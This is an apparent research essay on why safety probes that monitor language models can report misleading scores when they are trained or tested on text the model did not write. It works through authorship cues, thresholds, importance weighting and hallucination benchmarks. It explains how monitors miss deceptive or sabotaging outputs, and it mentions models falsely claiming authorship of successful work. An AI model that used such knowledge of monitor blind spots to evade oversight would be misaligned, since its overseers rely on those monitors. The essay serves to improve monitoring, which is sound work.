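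The researchers had GPT-5 generate 1,527 harmless choices, such as one between indie games and blockbuster games, to avoid topics on which safety training would dictate the answer. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in favour of the option the model had not chosen.

| Inserted text | Detected | Resisted without detecting | Detected without resisting |
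|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus never raised a false alarm on its own untouched answers. Some other models did, including Gemini 3 Flash, which wrongly flagged its own reasoning in 7.9% of cases. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing. The default question asked for an immediate one-word answer. With the most effective prompt, Opus's detection rate for inserted reasoning rose to 95%.

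Opus wrote the inserted text for these tests after being told to argue for a given option. The text was off-policy only because the researchers had moved it to a new context, but it still contained cues that Opus could detect. Opus rarely shows its reasoning in visible tags when answering casual questions, and when it explained how it had detected inserted reasoning, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time. When the researchers supplied five of its normal answers as a style guide for writing the inserts, detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%.

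The style of the inserted text mainly affected detection, while its content mainly affected resistance. When other models rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus would detect it rose almost fivefold, but the odds of resistance did not clearly change. Text that argued against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but less than doubled the odds of detection. Whether a model changes its answer is therefore poor evidence of whether it has recognised a prefill.

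Recognition was even less reliable in longer transcripts. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro said it remembered the whole thinking process. The results also depended on tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. The tested models received these tags, but the software's transcript viewer did not show them. Opus denied writing 34% of ordinary chat transcripts with the tags and 10% after the researchers removed them. The tags had the opposite effect on coding transcripts and almost no effect on transcripts of harmless agent tasks.

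A probe's training data can contain traces like these tags, left by the software that produced the data. A researcher who checks only the displayed text will not find them.

Models rarely mention signs of tampering unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering, although Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced turns with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked directly. A normal-looking continuation therefore doesn't show that the model processed the prefill as it would its own text.

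A probe could therefore use a cue about whether the model wrote the text, at least in large post-trained models. G. and Lindsey provide the evidence from activations, while Wang and colleagues studied only model outputs. Neither group trained a probe to detect misbehaviour, so their results don't show that any particular probe uses the cue. Training would teach a probe to use it only where authorship correlates with the label, as it largely did in the coup-probe data.

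## How the mismatch raises or lowers a reported score

A probe's reported score comes from a test set, while its true score is the one it would get on the monitored model's own responses in deployment. Off-policy test data can make the reported score higher or lower than the true score, and researchers have measured gaps in both directions with hallucination probes. One dataset can also have several faults that shift the score in opposite directions, so a researcher who distrusts a score of 0.95 cannot tell from the number alone whether it is too high or too low.

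| How the test text differs from the model's own responses | Effect |
|---|---|
| The author predicts the label, and the probe uses an authorship cue | Score too high |
| The bad examples are blatant, or the harmless ones unusually plain | Score too high |
| The bad examples are subtler than the model's own failures | Score too low |
| The bad examples lack an internal state that the probe detects | Score too low |
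| Some examples have the wrong label | Score usually too low |
| Harmless text scores higher or lower overall | Wrong threshold, so more missed cases or more false alarms |

### When authorship predicts the label

Large post-trained models appear to represent whether they wrote a text, so a probe can learn to use that information. An example with invented numbers illustrates the damage. A researcher has people write all the bad examples and uses the model's own answers as the harmless ones. The probe has two features, one tracking the behaviour and one tracking authorship. Within each class, the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The class averages differ by 1 on the behaviour feature and by 3 on the authorship feature.

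The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If positive and negative scores each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the positive average is higher by d, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative score has an average of d and a variance of 2. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

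The best linear probe weights each feature by how well it separates the classes, so authorship gets three times the weight of behaviour. Along the probe's direction, the class averages are √(1² + 3²) = √10 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(√10/√2) ≈ 0.99.

In deployment, the model writes every response, so the authorship feature now has the same average in both classes. But it still varies between responses, and the probe gives it three times the weight of the behaviour feature. The average probe scores of the two classes are therefore only 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC falls to Φ(0.316/√2) ≈ 0.59. A probe that used only the behaviour feature would have an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76.

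Recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls even further, from 80% to 2%. The operator can't detect this drop from the false-positive rate, because the harmless test examples already came from the model and the threshold still flags 1% of them. If people had written the harmless examples and the model had written the bad ones, the fault would be obvious, because a 1% threshold set on the human text would flag about 70% of the model's harmless responses.

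A more complex probe would not help. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that when features are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes, no combination of them, linear or nonlinear, has a higher true-positive rate than the best linear one at any false-positive rate. Any probe that fits these training data well will use the cue.

Correlated features can make a probe worse than guessing on the model's own responses. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) derives how the best achievable AUROC depends on the correlation between two features. Suppose the two features in the example have a correlation of 0.5 within each class. Subtracting some of the behaviour feature then cancels noise in the authorship feature, so the best probe for the off-policy data gives behaviour a negative weight. Its AUROC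 is 0.98 on that data and 0.44 on the model's own responses.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) produced this effect deliberately in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained X-ray classifiers on equal numbers of patients from two hospital systems and varied how they divided the pneumonia cases between them. When 5% of patients at each system had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital system. When the rates were 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 at the third. The third system's test set contained 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far larger than chance would explain.

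The hospital here corresponds to the author of a response. A separate network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two original sources, partly from metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. In the full dataset, pneumonia was far more common at one of the two systems, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A pneumonia classifier trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 within one system and 0.733 within the other. Researchers can run the same check on a probe by computing its AUROC separately for each author, but only if each author wrote both good and bad examples.

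A probe can also learn wording that happens to correlate with the label. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts, including one for Gemma-3-4b-it that was 98.8% accurate on data like its training set. On new data, it caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and wrongly flagged 9.4% of ordinary instructions from another dataset. At that threshold, it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The paper suggests comparing probes with a simple classifier that only counts short word sequences. If the classifier does about as well, the probe may have learned surface patterns.

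Even without any such cue, examples can be too easy to classify, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately tend to get very sick patients and very healthy controls, so they overestimate both the share of sick people a test catches and the share of healthy people it clears. A dataset of elaborate invented sabotage and simple factual answers has the same problem because it leaves out the ambiguous cases.

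### Thresholds set on the wrong harmless text

A probe can rank responses well and still make a poor monitor if its threshold is wrong. In another invented example, a probe's scores average 0 on the model's own harmless responses and 3 on its bad ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The AUROC is 0.98. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of the bad responses.

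| Harmless text used to set the threshold | Threshold | False-positive rate in deployment | Recall in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Text that scores 1 higher | 3.33 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Text that scores 1 lower | 1.33 | 9% | 95% |

The test may not reveal the problem. If the bad test examples come from the same source and their scores shift by the same amount, the researcher still measures an AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of 75%. An operator who then sees almost no false alarms in deployment may think the monitor is working well, even though it is missing most of the bad responses.

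*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measured such shifts in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These detectors score users' prompts, not the model's responses, but their thresholds can fail in the same way. For each of four chat models, the researchers set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. The probes then flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real users. The researchers set each threshold on only 200 prompts, but chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%. Dolly prompts were also among the probes' harmless training examples, and they scored lower than real users' prompts.

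Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate close to 5% but also reduced the average share of attacks caught, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates had depended on far more false alarms than planned. A small change in a threshold can also greatly change the share of attacks caught. Another detector in the study caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%.

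On-policy responses do not prevent the problem if the tasks differ. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds on an AI agent's own runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, and tested them on the same agent's runs on other tasks. Each case covered ten attempts at a task and counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% of cases for a probe on activations and 20% for a monitor that also used the text. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, the probability of a result as bad as the probe's would have been about 0.2%.

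Gao distinguishes this mismatch from a shortage of harmless examples. Under Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a 1% limit. Having enough cases does not help if they come from the wrong source.

Threshold errors are the easiest kind to correct. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The detector's scores on clean text differed between subjects such as mathematics and news summaries, but it could still tell triggered queries from clean ones. Its lowest AUROC was 0.874, on the summaries. *SpecGuard* therefore recommends keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic. A developer can usually do this for a probe, because a deployed model produces plenty of harmless responses.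 If one response in 10,000 is bad, the few bad ones in an unlabelled sample will hardly change a threshold set to flag 1% of responses.

### Bad examples that are harder than the model's own

Off-policy data can make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher trains a probe on a model's own lies, and the probe uses two features. One tracks a conflict between the reply and the facts, and separates lies from honest replies by 1. The other tracks an internal state that leads the model to lie, and separates them by 2. The probe's AUROC on the model's own lies is Φ(√5/√2) ≈ 0.94.

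The researcher then tests the probe on lies that people wrote, in contexts that give the model no reason to lie. The conflict is still there, but the internal state is missing. The class averages are now 1/√5 apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. The probe would still score 0.94 on the model's own lies.

*Testing few shot coup probes* predicts a difference of this kind, but expresses the hope that a probe trained on off-policy examples would still catch the first few real attempts, whose activations could then be added to the training data.

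People may also write subtler examples than the model would. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested seldom used evasive wording, so a test set full of it would be harder for a monitor than those agents' usual behavior. In the threshold example, suppose the bad examples people write average 2 and the model's own average 3. At a 1% false-positive rate on the test, recall is then 37% on the test but 75% in deployment. A threshold that was too high also gave 37% recall, but in that case the monitor did miss 63% of the bad responses in deployment.

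Labelling errors usually lower a score too. For example, an editor who tries to make a sentence false may leave it true. If one in ten examples labelled bad is harmless, an AUROC of 0.98 falls to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.93. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier can score better on outside data than on data from its original source if the outside labels are cleaner.

An authorship cue can also lower a score if the test set reverses the pattern in the training set. The probe in the two-feature example learned to treat human writing as a sign of bad behaviour. Its AUROC would be 0.04 on a test set where people wrote the harmless responses and the model wrote the bad ones.

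### A low report and a worse monitor

A poor score on off-policy data may mean that the monitor is bad or only that the test is misleading. In the two examples with pairs of features, the researcher can distinguish these two cases by varying both the training data and the test data.

| Example | Training data | AUROC on off-policy test | AUROC on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship cue | Off-policy | 0.99 | 0.59 |
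| Authorship cue | The model's own | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Missing internal state | Off-policy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Missing internal state | The model's own | 0.62 | 0.94 |

In each row, the gap between the two scores is the error in the reported score. The last column shows which monitor is better. When the off-policy examples lack the internal state, a probe trained on them never learns to use it. That probe's reported score of 0.76 is accurate, but the probe is a worse monitor than the one trained on the model's own lies, which has a reported score of 0.62.

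In both examples, a researcher with only the off-policy test would choose the wrong probe. Off-policy testing can therefore mislead researchers even when they are only comparing monitors, because the errors in the scores may not cancel out.

Researchers who have some labelled on-policy examples can look for the cause of a gap. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for dividing a change in a model's loss (its average penalty for errors) into three parts. One part comes from a larger share of hard but familiar examples, such as subtle lies of a known type. Another comes from a changed relationship between the features and the label, as when authorship stops predicting bad behaviour. The rest comes from examples that were rare or absent in training. More training data of the missing kind may fix this last problem, but more data with the same authorship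 pattern would not fix the second.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Learning theory offers a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

Applied to a probe h, the terms have the following meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the probe's error on the target data, here the model's own responses. It is the share of responses that the probe classifies wrongly at its threshold.
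- ε_S(h) is its error on the source data, here the off-policy responses.
- d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) measures how different the two kinds of data are for a class of classifiers H, such as all linear probes on one layer. Any two classifiers in H will disagree on some share of the source data and some share of the target data. Half of d_HΔH is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair can produce.
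- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large if no one probe works on both kinds of data.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The probe h can be wrong on target data only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on target data at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on source data, and on source data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound, which shrinks as the sample grows.

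The bound is often too loose to give a useful number. In the authorship example, suppose half the responses are bad and the threshold lies midway between the class averages. The probe is wrong on 6% of the off-policy responses and 48% of the model's own. The divergence term is at least 0.43, because two classifiers in H, one that flags apparent human writing and one that never flags anything, disagree on 50% of the off-policy data and only 7% of the model's own. Even separate probes for the two kinds of data would have errors of at least 6% and 31%, so λ is at least 0.37. Adding these two terms to the 6% off-policy error gives a bound of at least 0.86, while random guessing would have an error of 0.5.

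Researchers can still use the divergence to compare datasets. They can estimate a simpler version of it without behaviour labels by training a classifier to tell off-policy from on-policy responses. If the classifier gets 10% of each kind wrong, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on product reviews, training classifiers on reviews of one type of product to judge whether clothing reviews were positive. Sources further from clothing led to higher errors, although for books and DVDs the divergence alone made the bound too large to be informative.

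There is no similar shortcut for estimating λ, because that requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews, because words of praise mean much the same for any product. For monitors, a missing internal state or a misleading cue could make λ large.

The bound also limits overall error, which is a poor measure when bad behaviour is rare. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.01% and a recall of zero.

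### Reweighting off-policy responses

Researchers can try to correct an off-policy test by importance weighting, as in reinforcement learning. Each response gets the weight

w(y|x) = π(y|x)/q(y|x)

where π is the monitored model's distribution and q is the one that produced the test data.

Suppose a model hides its errors with a flat denial in 20% of cases and a change of subject in 80%, but a person writes a test set with 80% denials and 20% changes of subject. The monitor catches 90% of the denials and 40% of the changes of subject, so its recall on the test is 80%. To correct for the mismatch, each denial should get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each change of subject a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted recall is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 50%, which is the monitor's true recall.

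*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) sets out two conditions for this correction. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must be the same in the source and target distributions, and the source must cover everything that occurs in the target. Monitors largely meet the first condition when the context is the same, because the score a monitor gives a text does not depend on who wrote it.

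To calculate the weights, a researcher also needs q. Forced decoding gives the probability that an open model, or the monitored model in a different context, would have written a response. Nobody can calculate the probability that a person would have written a particular 200-word message, so exact weights are unavailable for human-written or hand-edited text.

Even when the probabilities are known, the weights soon become extreme. A response's weight is the product of its per-token ratios, so a ratio of 1.1 at every token gives a 100-token response a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If one response has that weight and 99 others have a weight of 1, weighted recall depends almost entirely on whether the monitor caught that one response.

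*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where the software that generates a model's responses and the software that trains the model may assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In long agent transcripts, these small differences can accumulate until the importance weights span several orders of magnitude.

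*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that in many settings the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/q) over the model's own responses. If this average is log 1.1 per token, a test needs about 13,800 responses when each is 100 tokens long, and about 5 × 10²⁰ when each is 500 tokens long.

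For a rare event, the divergence that matters is between q and the model's own responses of that kind. Off-policy examples of sabotage could therefore be usable even if they look nothing like the model's ordinary writing, as long as they closely resemble its own sabotage.

Most remedies reduce the variance but add bias. Developers often cap the weights, for example. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 13,800 into 117, but the result no longer describes the model's own distribution. Dividing by the total weight also adds some bias, and *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

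Probes that score each token separately need a smaller correction, because the weight for token t can leave out all later tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this kind of weight for training language models and proves that it has lower variance than the weight for the whole response. But the weight at the hundredth token is still a product of 100 ratios.

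Importance weighting is most practical for one-word answers, or for responses from a version of the model that has barely changed. It cannot correct for responses that are missing from the sample. Suppose 30% of a model's lies take a form that appears in no test example, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. The monitor's true recall could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, and reweighting the test examples would not narrow that range.

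## Hallucination probes tested on edited text and on the model's own errors

Off-policy and on-policy tests are easiest to compare on hallucinations, because models produce plenty of them. CH-Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison. They call a hallucination organic if the model produced it, and synthetic if someone created it by editing a response or its source.

Their model, Llama-2-13b, is old and had no post-training. G. and Lindsey found no clear authorship effect in one such base model, so the gaps may differ in current assistants.

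### Two kinds of error in three tasks

In each task, Llama-2-13b had to write a response based on a source. Unsupported statements counted as hallucinations even if they were true. One news article predicted six to nine hurricanes, but the model wrote six to 11 in its summary. In a conversation about bowling, the model wrote that a "turkey" takes four strikes in a row, but the number in the source was three. Given only a restaurant's name and its high prices, the model added a riverside location and a nearby Indian restaurant.

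Three annotators marked the shortest stretch of text in each response that would have to change to make it faithful. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it, and a response counted as hallucinated if it contained any such token. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.39 on news and 0.55 on restaurants on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

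The altered news summaries came from BUMP, an existing dataset. For the dialogues and restaurant descriptions, the researchers changed the source rather than the response. ChatGPT changed the dialogue sources, and the researchers fixed its failed attempts. For the restaurants, they picked a random number of the listed attributes, from one to all but one and half the list on average, and either deleted them or replaced them with others from the dataset. The faithful examples in all three synthetic sets were human responses with their original sources.

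### What carried over between the two kinds

The researchers trained attention-pooling probes on every layer and combined their predictions. In the table below, the random-flagging scores for the model's own responses come from the researchers' tuned baseline. Half of each edited set is hallucinated, so flagging everything in a set gives an F1 of 0.67.

| Task | Training data | F1 on the model's own responses | F1 on the edited set |
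|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | The model's own responses | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| | Edited set | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| | None (random flagging) | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Dialogue | The model's own responses | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Edited set | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | None (random flagging) | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Restaurants | The model's own responses | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | Edited set | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| | None (random flagging) | 0.71 | 0.67 |

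In every task, the probe trained on edited examples did much better on other edited examples than on the model's own responses. In the restaurant task, it was almost perfect on edited examples, but its F1 on the model's own errors was no higher than that of random flagging.

Training on edited data worked best for news, where the probe improved most over random flagging, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.43. That F1 was still the lowest of the three probes, but the dialogue probe beat random flagging by only 0.04. Even on news, the probe barely beat simply flagging responses to which the model gave a low average log-probability, which requires no probe. That method scored 0.64 on news, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.72 on restaurants.

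The restaurant probe may still have learned something useful. A badly set threshold can lower F1 even when the probe ranks examples well, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not report an AUROC, which measures ranking without depending on a threshold.

Probes trained on the model's own responses transferred better to edited text than probes trained on edited text did to the model's own responses, except on news. The restaurant probe's F1 rose from 0.90 on the model's own descriptions to 0.94 on the edited set, probably because the edits made the errors more blatant. Changing half of a restaurant's attributes can create several contradictions, while a description by the model may contain a single unsupported detail. A probe that has learned to find subtle errors can often find blatant ones too, but the reverse may not hold.

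On news, the probe trained on the model's own summaries had an F1 score of 0.17 on the altered ones. Unless its alarms were worse than random, it caught only about a tenth of them. Its threshold may have been too high for this text, if it gives human-written bullet points lower scores overall than Llama's summaries. The probe may also have relied on an internal state that is present only when the model itself makes an error. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest another cause, that BUMP and their own annotators defined hallucination differently. The F1 score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

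### Other differences between the two datasets

Labels for the model's own responses were probably less reliable than those for the synthetic sets, where the label follows from the edit. Even after receiving the labelled training data and a round of practice with feedback, a professional annotator reached an F1 of only 0.55 on the news summaries. Cleaner labels alone could make a probe look better on edited text.

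The share of hallucinated responses, which affects F1, also differed between the model's own text and the edited text. For news, it was 28% in the model's own summaries and 50% in the edited set. A probe that catches 80% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 13% of faithful ones has an F1 of 0.75 when 28% of the summaries are hallucinated and 0.83 when 50% are. The news probe scored 0.75 when trained and tested on the model's own summaries and 0.86 when trained and tested on edited ones, so the different shares could account for most of that gap. They can't explain the restaurant results, where the shares were 54% and 50%.

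Edited examples were scarce only in the news task, which had 1,778 edited summaries and 4,684 written by the model. The other two tasks had two to three times as many edited examples as model responses in total, but the researchers say they matched the size of the training sets. The dialogue scores are less precise than the others because the model wrote only 924 dialogue responses, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing.

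Even with equal labels, shares and sizes, the comparison would not isolate the effect of authorship, because the edited sets replaced both the model's writing with human writing and its natural errors with planted ones. The researchers could have separated the two changes by planting errors in Llama's own faithful responses, but they did not.

### HaluEval's invented answers

Many later detectors were tested on benchmarks that include prewritten wrong answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best known, *HaluEval*. They took 10,000 examples each from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and news summaries, and had ChatGPT write a hallucinated counterpart to each correct response.

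For question answering, ChatGPT received a passage, a question, the right answer and instructions to write a plausible but false answer. The prompt described four ways to get the answer wrong, such as contradicting the passage or answering at the wrong level of detail. ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question and picked the more plausible one. For example, it answered a question about a politician's party with "Labour Party" when the right answer was "Conservative".

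The selection step makes the errors harder to detect, but who wrote an answer still predicts its label, because ChatGPT wrote every wrong answer and the right answers came from the original dataset. Length may be another cue, because a right answer could be a single word and the instructions let the wrong answer run about five words longer.

ChatGPT, which was not trained to detect these errors, classified only 62.59% of the question-answering examples correctly when Li and colleagues showed it one answer at a time. Trained detectors do much better. *From Detection to Diagnosis*, a 2026 paper, reports that Lynx-8B, a text-based hallucination detector, reached an F1 of 0.87 on HaluEval but only 0.60 on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which people marked the hallucinated words. Its accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 81%, so part of the F1 gap may come from different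 shares of hallucinated responses in the two datasets.

HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to user requests, and human annotators found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. The rate on typical requests was probably lower, because Li and colleagues selected requests on which ChatGPT's repeated answers disagreed most. These responses are on-policy for ChatGPT but off-policy for any model that outsiders can probe.

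### PARALLAX and its text baseline

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that flaws in such benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven other open models. They call four of the datasets teacher-forced, meaning that the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. The name is misleading, because teacher forcing does not require the prompt to contain both.

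As a control, they built a baseline that uses only the answers' words. It represents each text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures how similar two texts are. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If simply comparing words can nearly separate the classes, a high probe score is no evidence that the probe detects anything inside the model.

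The baseline is a less convincing control than it appears from its score. The published formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which gives one number per question, so it cannot rank the two answers. If the researchers compared each answer with the reference, the right answers would match it perfectly, and the baseline would depend on an answer key that no deployed monitor has. A classifier given only the question and one answer would be a fairer test of whether the label can be predicted from the wording.

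HaluEval's standard test gives the model only one of the two answers, picked at random, so it is also unclear whether the benchmark is the reason both were in the prompt.

The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, averages the activations over a response at four upper layers and feeds the differences between layers to a linear classifier. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but fell to 0.62 on responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated live.

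This comparison changes who wrote the answers but keeps the benchmark and the model the same, as an on-policy check should. But the paper does not report how the researchers labelled the new answers, how many were wrong, or whether they retrained DRIFT on them. Retraining matters because a probe that fails without it may only have learned the wrong cue, whereas a probe that still fails afterward has found little signal in the model's own errors.

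Several of the paper's figures also contradict each other.

| Result | Main results table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.64 when the researchers tested transfer between datasets; 0.91 when they verified high scores |
| DRIFT on the medical questions | 0.55 | 0.40 in the transfer results; 0.89 in the verification |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 in the transfer results |
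| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.39 to 0.78 | "between 0.43 and 0.57" |
| Text baseline on HaluBench | 0.77 | About 0.50 in a figure |

The transfer results include probes trained and tested on the same dataset, whose scores should roughly match those in the main table. If 0.64 were the correct score for HaluEval's supplied answers, generating answers live would have barely changed the score. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 fits what CH-Wang and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

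### Who wrote the "live" responses

Hussain and Kantarcioglu class two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live and describe their responses as freely generated, but the model they probed almost certainly did not write those responses. Both datasets predate the release of Llama-3.3-70B in December 2024, and their labels belong to the responses stored in them. The paper also lists a single HaluBench set, with 250 hallucinated and 250 faithful responses, for all twelve models. If each model had written its own responses, these counts would have differed between models.

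According to *Token-Guard* (2026), HaluBench includes HaluEval's question-answering examples, which are among the data that the paper criticises. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own transfer results are consistent with this overlap, since a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench and close to 0.5 on most other datasets.

The comparison of teacher-forced and live data in *PARALLAX* is therefore mostly between two kinds of off-policy data. DRIFT's 0.91 on HaluBench suggests that Llama's activations can reveal errors in text from other sources, although the text baseline reached 0.77 on the same examples. Most methods scored near chance on RAGTruth, and the researchers treat this as the limit for detection on live responses. However, these scores are weak evidence of how well a probe could detect Llama's own errors. They also don't set a general limit for text from other models,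 since the probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) averaged 0.857 on responses from six models.

*CHORD* (2026) gives the model only the passage and question from each HaluEval example and has it write its own answer, keeping the dataset's correct and hallucinated answers for evaluation. This makes the responses on-policy, but someone still has to decide whether each one is right.

### Different models make different mistakes

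A supplied wrong answer may be plausible but not one the monitored model would give. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models fail on the same questions. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of factual questions and counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts. They then asked again with different prompts, such as requests to be truthful or questions in the voice of a particular character.

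Depending on the model and prompt, 3–14% of the known answers became wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the arctic fox when prompted for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

Different models seldom failed on the same questions. Of the questions that two models both knew and at least one got wrong, both failed on only 9–16%. The overlap between two prompts for the same model was 29–47%. So a benchmark that pairs every question with a fixed wrong answer will include many wrong answers to questions that the monitored model would have answered correctly.

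In a footnote, *HACK* adds that a probe trained on data not specific to the model was worse at detecting the model's own hallucinations. An earlier paper from the same group, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), describes such an experiment. The researchers trained linear probes on two kinds of data. The generic data paired each question with either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, which a Mistral model had written on request. The model-specific data contained the monitored model's own right and wrong answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer. The researchers tested every probe on the model's own answers, and those trained on generic data always did worse.

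For the Mistral probes, the generic wrong answers also came from a Mistral model, either the same one or a closely related one, but they were still not good substitutes. That model had been instructed to give false answers, and the probe scored those answers without the instruction.

The researchers also tried to predict Mistral's errors from its activations on the question, before it had written anything. Probes trained on the model's own errors did this well enough to be useful, but those trained on generic answers performed at or below chance. Generic data cannot provide training examples for this task, because the activations on the question are the same whichever answer the researcher attaches afterwards.

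Besides authorship, the two datasets differed in the errors they covered. The generic one included questions that the model could not answer, while the model-specific one included only errors on questions whose answers it knew, so some of the gap may come from training on a different type of hallucination. The prompt used to elicit the errors mattered less. In *HACK*, probes trained on a model's errors under one prompt lost less than five percentage points of accuracy on its errors under another.

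### HELM and activations recorded during generation

In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) built HELM, a benchmark based on models' own errors. Six open models continued Wikipedia articles, and pairs of annotators checked every sentence against Wikipedia and Google. HELM also includes the activations each model computed while writing, because earlier benchmarks provided only text, which came from hand-written rules or a single model. Su and colleagues argue that a detector that works separately from generation cannot analyse how a particular model comes to hallucinate.

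Forced decoding can recover the same activations, so recording them during generation mainly protects against lost prompts and changed formatting. HELM's greater advantage is that it pairs each model's activations with text the model wrote itself.

Su and colleagues also collected training data without annotators. They cut a Wikipedia article off just before a name or other entity and let the model continue. If the continuation began with the right entity, they labelled it faithful, and if the entity was missing altogether, they labelled it a hallucination. These labels are crude, because a continuation can be true without naming the expected entity. But the model writes every response, and the method can easily produce thousands of examples.

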